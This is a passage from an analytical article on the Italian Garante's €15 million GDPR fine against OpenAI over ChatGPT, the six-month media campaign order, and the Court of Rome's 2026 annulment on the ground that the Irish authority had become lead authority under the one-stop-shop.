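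The Garante pointed to another part of the same judgment, under which a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR. The Garante wrote that the duty to comply does not depend on commercial success, and that OpenAI was negligent to believe it could wait to comply until ChatGPT became popular. It also rejected a lack of staff as an excuse. It found OpenAI grossly negligent because the company had launched a service that used personal data worldwide without even minimum measures to comply.

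This is a reasonable answer for the breaches connected with the launch. It fits the other two less well, because the Garante applied its finding of negligence to all the breaches but explained it almost entirely by the launch. OpenAI's mistake about the leak was choosing the wrong authority while it was setting up an Irish company, and its failure over the campaign came about six weeks after the Garante had first intervened. The Garante also did not answer OpenAI's main procedural complaint, that the Office had said nothing about fault in the notice.

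Such gaps can matter in court. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules. The ruling, described in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), came days before the one on OpenAI.

### The six-month media campaign

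The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It was the first time the Garante had used this power, which comes from Article 166(7) of Italy's Privacy Code. OpenAI had to submit a plan within 60 days and start the campaign within 45 days of the Garante's approval. The campaign had to explain how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects data from users and non-users for training, and how people can object or have their data deleted.

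The Garante said it ordered the new campaign because the 2023 one had failed, leaving people unaware of their rights. The new order was also more precise, setting a fixed duration and requiring a report on the results. But OpenAI had already been fined for the earlier failure, and in its appeal it argued that the new campaign was disproportionate and that the Garante had not given sufficient reasons for it.

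### Reactions to the fine

OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* (2024), it said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which would put that revenue at a little over €750,000. In another part of the statement, quoted by SpaceDaily, OpenAI said the Garante's approach "undermines Italy's AI ambitions".

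The comparison with Italian revenue is striking, but the GDPR bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover so that a fine can deter a large company even where its local sales are small. OpenAI's Italian revenue for January to March 2023 is also redacted in the published text of Decision 755, so outsiders cannot check the figure. OpenAI's point about timing is reasonable, because it began earning money from ChatGPT only in February 2023, and most of the 2023 turnover that the Garante used probably came after the breaches.

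The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary treated the breaches as difficult to contest, but it questioned the size of the €15 million fine when the Garante announced it. It noted that the amount was not far below the €20 million fine against Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

The Garante's best defence of the total is that it was well below the legal maximum and covered a service that had reached millions of people. This supports the €9 million for the three launch breaches more than the €5.68 million for the campaign. OpenAI had disobeyed a clear instruction about the campaign, and non-users had lost their main chance to learn about the training. But the Garante did not explain why a poorly executed campaign, which OpenAI had offered to repeat, deserved a fine more than half as large as the one for the launch breaches.

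The announcement caused some confusion about the decision's date. The decision was six weeks older than the EDPB's opinion on AI models, but on 20 December the Garante wrote that it had adopted the decision "in recent days" (*nei giorni scorsi*) and after the opinion. The law firm Lewis Silkin then told its readers that the Garante had cited the opinion in reaching its decision.

OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within 60 days. Instead it asked the Court of Rome to annul the fine and the campaign order, or at least to reduce the fine. Filing the appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine too, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million.

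## Which country's authority could decide, and why the fine was annulled

OpenAI's first ground of appeal was that the Garante had no power to adopt Decision 755, because by November 2024 the case belonged to the Irish authority. The Court of Rome agreed and annulled the fine on that ground alone.

### The one-stop-shop and OpenAI's move to Ireland

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each national authority enforces the law on its own territory, so a company with no EU establishment must deal with the authority of every member state in which it operates. Under the one-stop-shop in Article 56, a company with an EU establishment has a lead authority for cross-border matters, in the country of its main or only establishment. The lead authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. Meta, Google, Apple and other large American companies have their European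 headquarters in Ireland, so their lead authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

OpenAI gained an EU establishment while the Garante's case was under way:

- **24 March 2023:** OpenAI incorporates its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Ltd.
- **26 January 2024:** The Garante serves the notice.
- **15 February 2024:** The Irish authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and becomes the lead authority, 20 days after the notice.
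- **2 November 2024:** The Garante adopts Decision 755, more than eight months later.

The Irish company had existed for almost eleven months when it took over providing ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland in February 2024. Some accounts, including the one from Cross-Border Data Forum, wrongly date the company's creation to that month.

The GDPR has no rule for a company that gains an EU establishment in the middle of a case. In 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's competence becomes fixed, and suggested several possible moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision. In *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), the EDPB chose the final decision. Until then, the role of lead authority can pass to another country's authority. If a company creates its first EU establishment during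 a case, "every pending proceeding" moves to the authority there. The first authority's work remains valid, and the new one can use its evidence. The company must prove that the new establishment is genuine, so that it cannot move on paper to choose its regulator.

### How the Garante divided the case

In Decision 755 the Garante accepted that Ireland had become the lead authority and that Opinion 8/2019 required the transfer of pending cases. But it argued that this requirement applied only to infringements that were still going on. It relied on paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The EDPB took both terms from the European Court of Human Rights judgment *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic*. A continuing infringement is an act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one is a series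 of similar acts. The Garante contrasted both with completed infringements.

The Garante reasoned that Italy's authority remained competent to decide on any breach OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024, despite the later move to Ireland. The Garante saw no problem with two authorities punishing different breaches by the same company, as long as the fines remained proportionate.

The Garante's rule and the one that the court later adopted give different results for five of the six charges:

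| Charge | Date of the breach in Decision 755 | Who decides under the Garante's rule | Who decides under the court's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Completed on 30 November 2022 | Italy | Ireland |
| Information | Completed on 30 November 2022 | Italy | Ireland |
| Age checks | Completed on 30 November 2022 | Italy | Ireland |
| Data leak | Completed on 23 March 2023 | Italy | Ireland |
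| Public campaign | Completed on 15 May 2023 | Italy | Ireland |
| Accuracy | Still continuing on 15 February 2024 | Ireland | Ireland |

Some of these dates are hard to defend. The Garante found faults in a privacy policy of 14 March 2023, yet treated the breach as complete on 30 November 2022. The lack of an age check lasted until the restriction four months later, which fits the EDPB's definition of a continuing infringement. The Garante itself counted those months when it set the fine. It also split the question of legal basis and sent Ireland only the part about whether legitimate interest was valid.

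The date given for the failure to report the leak is more natural, because the report was due within 72 hours. The campaign had a deadline too, but Decision 755 records no radio or television campaign by the time Ireland became the lead authority, so the failure to run one could also count as continuing.

The Garante had a simpler argument available for the three launch breaches. By its own account, even if they were continuing breaches, they ended on 30 March 2023, long before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. The Garante did write that a case moves to another authority only if the infringement is still under way. But it then classified each breach as complete on a single day, which made its competence depend on a classification that OpenAI could easily dispute.

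### The appeal

OpenAI disputed them in its second ground of appeal, a fallback in case the court accepted the Garante's distinction. In its first ground, it rejected the distinction and argued that the whole case should have gone to Ireland. In the other eight, it challenged the use of the GDPR from launch day, each of the five findings, the fine, and the order to run a new campaign.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had asked for a full transfer before the Garante decided. In the published summary of its defence, which the Garante partly blacked out, OpenAI mentioned Ireland's role as lead authority only in connection with accuracy. At the hearing in April 2024, it pointed out that it now had an Irish establishment, but also offered to run a new campaign with the Garante. The judge did not discuss whether OpenAI should have objected sooner.

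After the court suspended the fine in March 2025, OpenAI provided the required guarantee on 22 May. The court planned to decide the case in December but postponed it for oral argument on 18 March 2026. Judge Colla announced the result that day, in judgment no. 4153/2026, and the court published her written reasons later.

### Why the court sided with OpenAI

In the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), Colla acknowledged that Opinion 8/2019 is not binding law but treated it as an authoritative guide to the GDPR. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, identifies her reading of the passage on new establishments as the central point of the decision. She concluded that the Garante should have transferred the case immediately, because the EDPB had written that every pending proceeding is transferred and the Garante had reached no final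 decision by 15 February 2024.

Colla then rejected the Garante's reading of paragraph 16. She reasoned that the word "mainly" shows the EDPB did not mean to cover only continuing infringements. The EDPB had explained that it mentioned them because, for an establishment to change, the infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time". Colla took this to mean that a change is more likely to affect a case about a long breach, but can also affect a case about a completed one.

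Her point about "mainly" is sound, but her reading of the explanation is less convincing. A case can last for years after a momentary breach, so the remark makes most sense if the EDPB meant changes during the breach itself. The ChatGPT taskforce used similar language in a footnote to its May 2024 report, quoted by Cross-Border Data Forum, which said that pending proceedings on infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the new lead authority. Colla did not mention the footnote. But the rest of the opinion favours OpenAI. In its conclusion, the EDPB allows the lead role to change until the final decision, with no exception for completed infringements.

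Colla also relied on legal certainty. Lawyers often disagree about whether a breach is continuing, so under the Garante's rule neither companies nor authorities could be sure which authority was competent. Competence should be decided first, but a court would have to examine the breaches themselves to settle it. And when a company faces several charges, different authorities could get different parts of the same case, as had happened here.

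The Garante's treatment of the launch breaches illustrates the problem. The argument is weaker for the leak, because no trial was needed to establish when the 72-hour reporting deadline had passed. A court can also look at the dates in an accusation without deciding whether it is true.

Both sides cited the principle that an act is subject to the law in force at the time. OpenAI took the relevant time to be November 2024, when the Garante adopted its decision, while the Garante took it to be the date of each breach. Colla considered the principle irrelevant because the law had stayed the same and only the facts had changed, when OpenAI gained an establishment in Ireland.

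Colla also noted in support that other European authorities had begun proceedings over the same conduct and then sent their files to Ireland. OpenAI had submitted documents to prove this, but Colla did not name the authorities. Their example shows that regulators can work with the court's rule, but not that the GDPR requires it, since an authority may have its own reasons for giving up a difficult case.

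### Exceptions and earlier Italian cases

Other authorities can sometimes act even when there is a lead authority. Under Article 56(2), a national authority can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country. Article 66 allows them to take urgent provisional measures, and a lead authority can also decline a case. Colla held that none of these exceptions applied, but did not go through the charges one by one.

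Article 56(2)'s exception for local cases matters most for the charge about the public campaign. The Garante had ordered OpenAI to inform people in Italy through Italian media, and OpenAI had disobeyed, so the matter was at least arguably local. The exception might not have saved that part of the fine, because an authority that wants to use it must first inform the lead authority, which can take over the case.

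Colla also cited two rulings, from 2022 and 2023, by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. They had upheld the Garante's power over companies that were Italian or had a stable presence in Italy, but OpenAI was not Italian and had no such presence. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because if the Garante could act only against such companies, it could not have opened the case against OpenAI. Yet Colla described the proceedings as "lawfully" opened (*legittimamente avviato*) in January 2024.

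The Garante was competent when it served the notice, but mistakenly kept the case after 15 February. Under Opinion 8/2019, the Irish authority could therefore use the evidence the Garante had collected.

Colla left the other nine grounds undecided. Italian courts generally avoid ruling on the merits when the wrong authority made the decision, because the right one has not yet considered the matter. She ordered each side to pay its own costs because the questions were new and she had not ruled on the rest of the appeal.

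The American law firm Wilson Sonsini, which acts for OpenAI, correctly wrote in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) that the court had annulled the decision "in its entirety". However, the judgment did not clear OpenAI of any charge.

### Does the ruling leave an enforcement gap?

The most detailed criticism is *Establish, Then Escape?* (June 2026), by Christakis and Monga, researchers at the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble. The paper argues that the court explained why the Garante lost competence but not how the Irish authority could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country. OpenAI had no such establishment until after its conduct at the launch had ended, so Christakis and Monga doubt that the Irish authority can punish that conduct. If they are right, no authority can now act on most of what OpenAI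 did during the launch period.

The wording of the GDPR gives this argument some support. Article 56 covers cross-border processing, and for a company with a single EU establishment, Article 4(23) defines this as processing "in the context of the activities" of that establishment. OpenAI Ireland did not exist when ChatGPT launched, so the processing at that time was hardly part of its activities. An EDPB opinion also cannot give an authority a power that the GDPR does not.

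Christakis and Monga illustrate the possible consequences with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has no EU establishment and that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. They argue that if DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, that fine would be invalid and all the other pending cases would end.

The best answer to these objections is that the EDPB considered this very situation and wrote that a case "will continue" before the new lead authority. That makes sense only if the new authority can decide the case. One of the EDPB's aims was to avoid cases that no authority considers its own. A lead authority is also better placed to collect a fine, because the company has a presence in its country. The Garante could still have objected to an Irish draft decision. DeepSeek could not escape simply by renting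 an office, because it would have to prove that the establishment was genuine.

Christakis and Monga also overstate two points. They write that the court erased the distinction between completed and continuing infringements "without examining it". Colla did not test how the Garante had classified each breach, but she gave several reasons why competence should not depend on the classification. They also write that Ireland had no connection to the conduct when it happened. ChatGPT had users in Ireland too, so the Irish authority had the same power over its own territory as the Garante had over Italy. The Irish authority's power to punish OpenAI for what happened to people in Italy and elsewhere remains doubtful.

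OpenAI's case is weak evidence that companies are gaming the system, as PPC Land suggests in its headline. The company set up its Irish subsidiary before the restriction of 30 March 2023 and ten months before the notice. Still, the court's rule creates an incentive to move, because a company under investigation gains a new regulator if it completes its move before the final decision. A slow investigation gives it more time to do so.

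### Was it the only fine over generative AI?

In a Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, Christakis described Decision 755 as the only final enforcement action in Europe over the launch period of generative AI. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations into ChatGPT. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another country's authority said on a call that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear soon, but by March 2026 no other authority had published one. Christakis suggested that the move to Ireland might have absorbed or frozen several national cases. That would fit the dates, but he had no direct evidence.

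The claim is true only of the launch period. In July 2026, the Garante also fined the company behind Character.AI over its generative AI chatbot. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that one of the breaches was appointing an EU representative late. Only companies without an EU establishment have to appoint one, so the Garante could probably act alone, as it had against OpenAI before February 2024. The ruling in OpenAI's favour does not prevent such cases.

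### A possible appeal and the files in Ireland

When the court announced its decision in March 2026, the Garante had not yet seen the reasons and said it could not judge whether to appeal. An appeal would go to the Court of Cassation. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, a timeline of the case, ends with the annulment, though that does not rule out an appeal.

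An appeal would also be the most obvious way to bring the question before the EU's Court of Justice. Colla decided the case without asking that court how to interpret Article 56. A court of last resort such as the Court of Cassation must normally refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice unless the answer is clear, and Christakis and Monga argue that the answer is unclear in this case. The same question could arise if another European authority fined a company that had recently moved to the EU.

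The judgment also leaves the next step in Ireland open. Colla wrote that the Garante should have transferred the case but did not order it to do so. She annulled the whole of Decision 755, although OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the campaign. Read literally, the judgment therefore also cancels the Garante's instruction to send the accuracy charge and the question of legitimate interest to Ireland. The cancellation probably makes little practical difference, since her reasoning requires a transfer anyway.

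By March 2026, the Irish authority had not published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. In other AI cases, it has obtained changes without imposing fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned data that the companies were still using or planned to use, so they are a poor guide to whether the Irish authority would punish OpenAI for what it did in 2022 and 2023.
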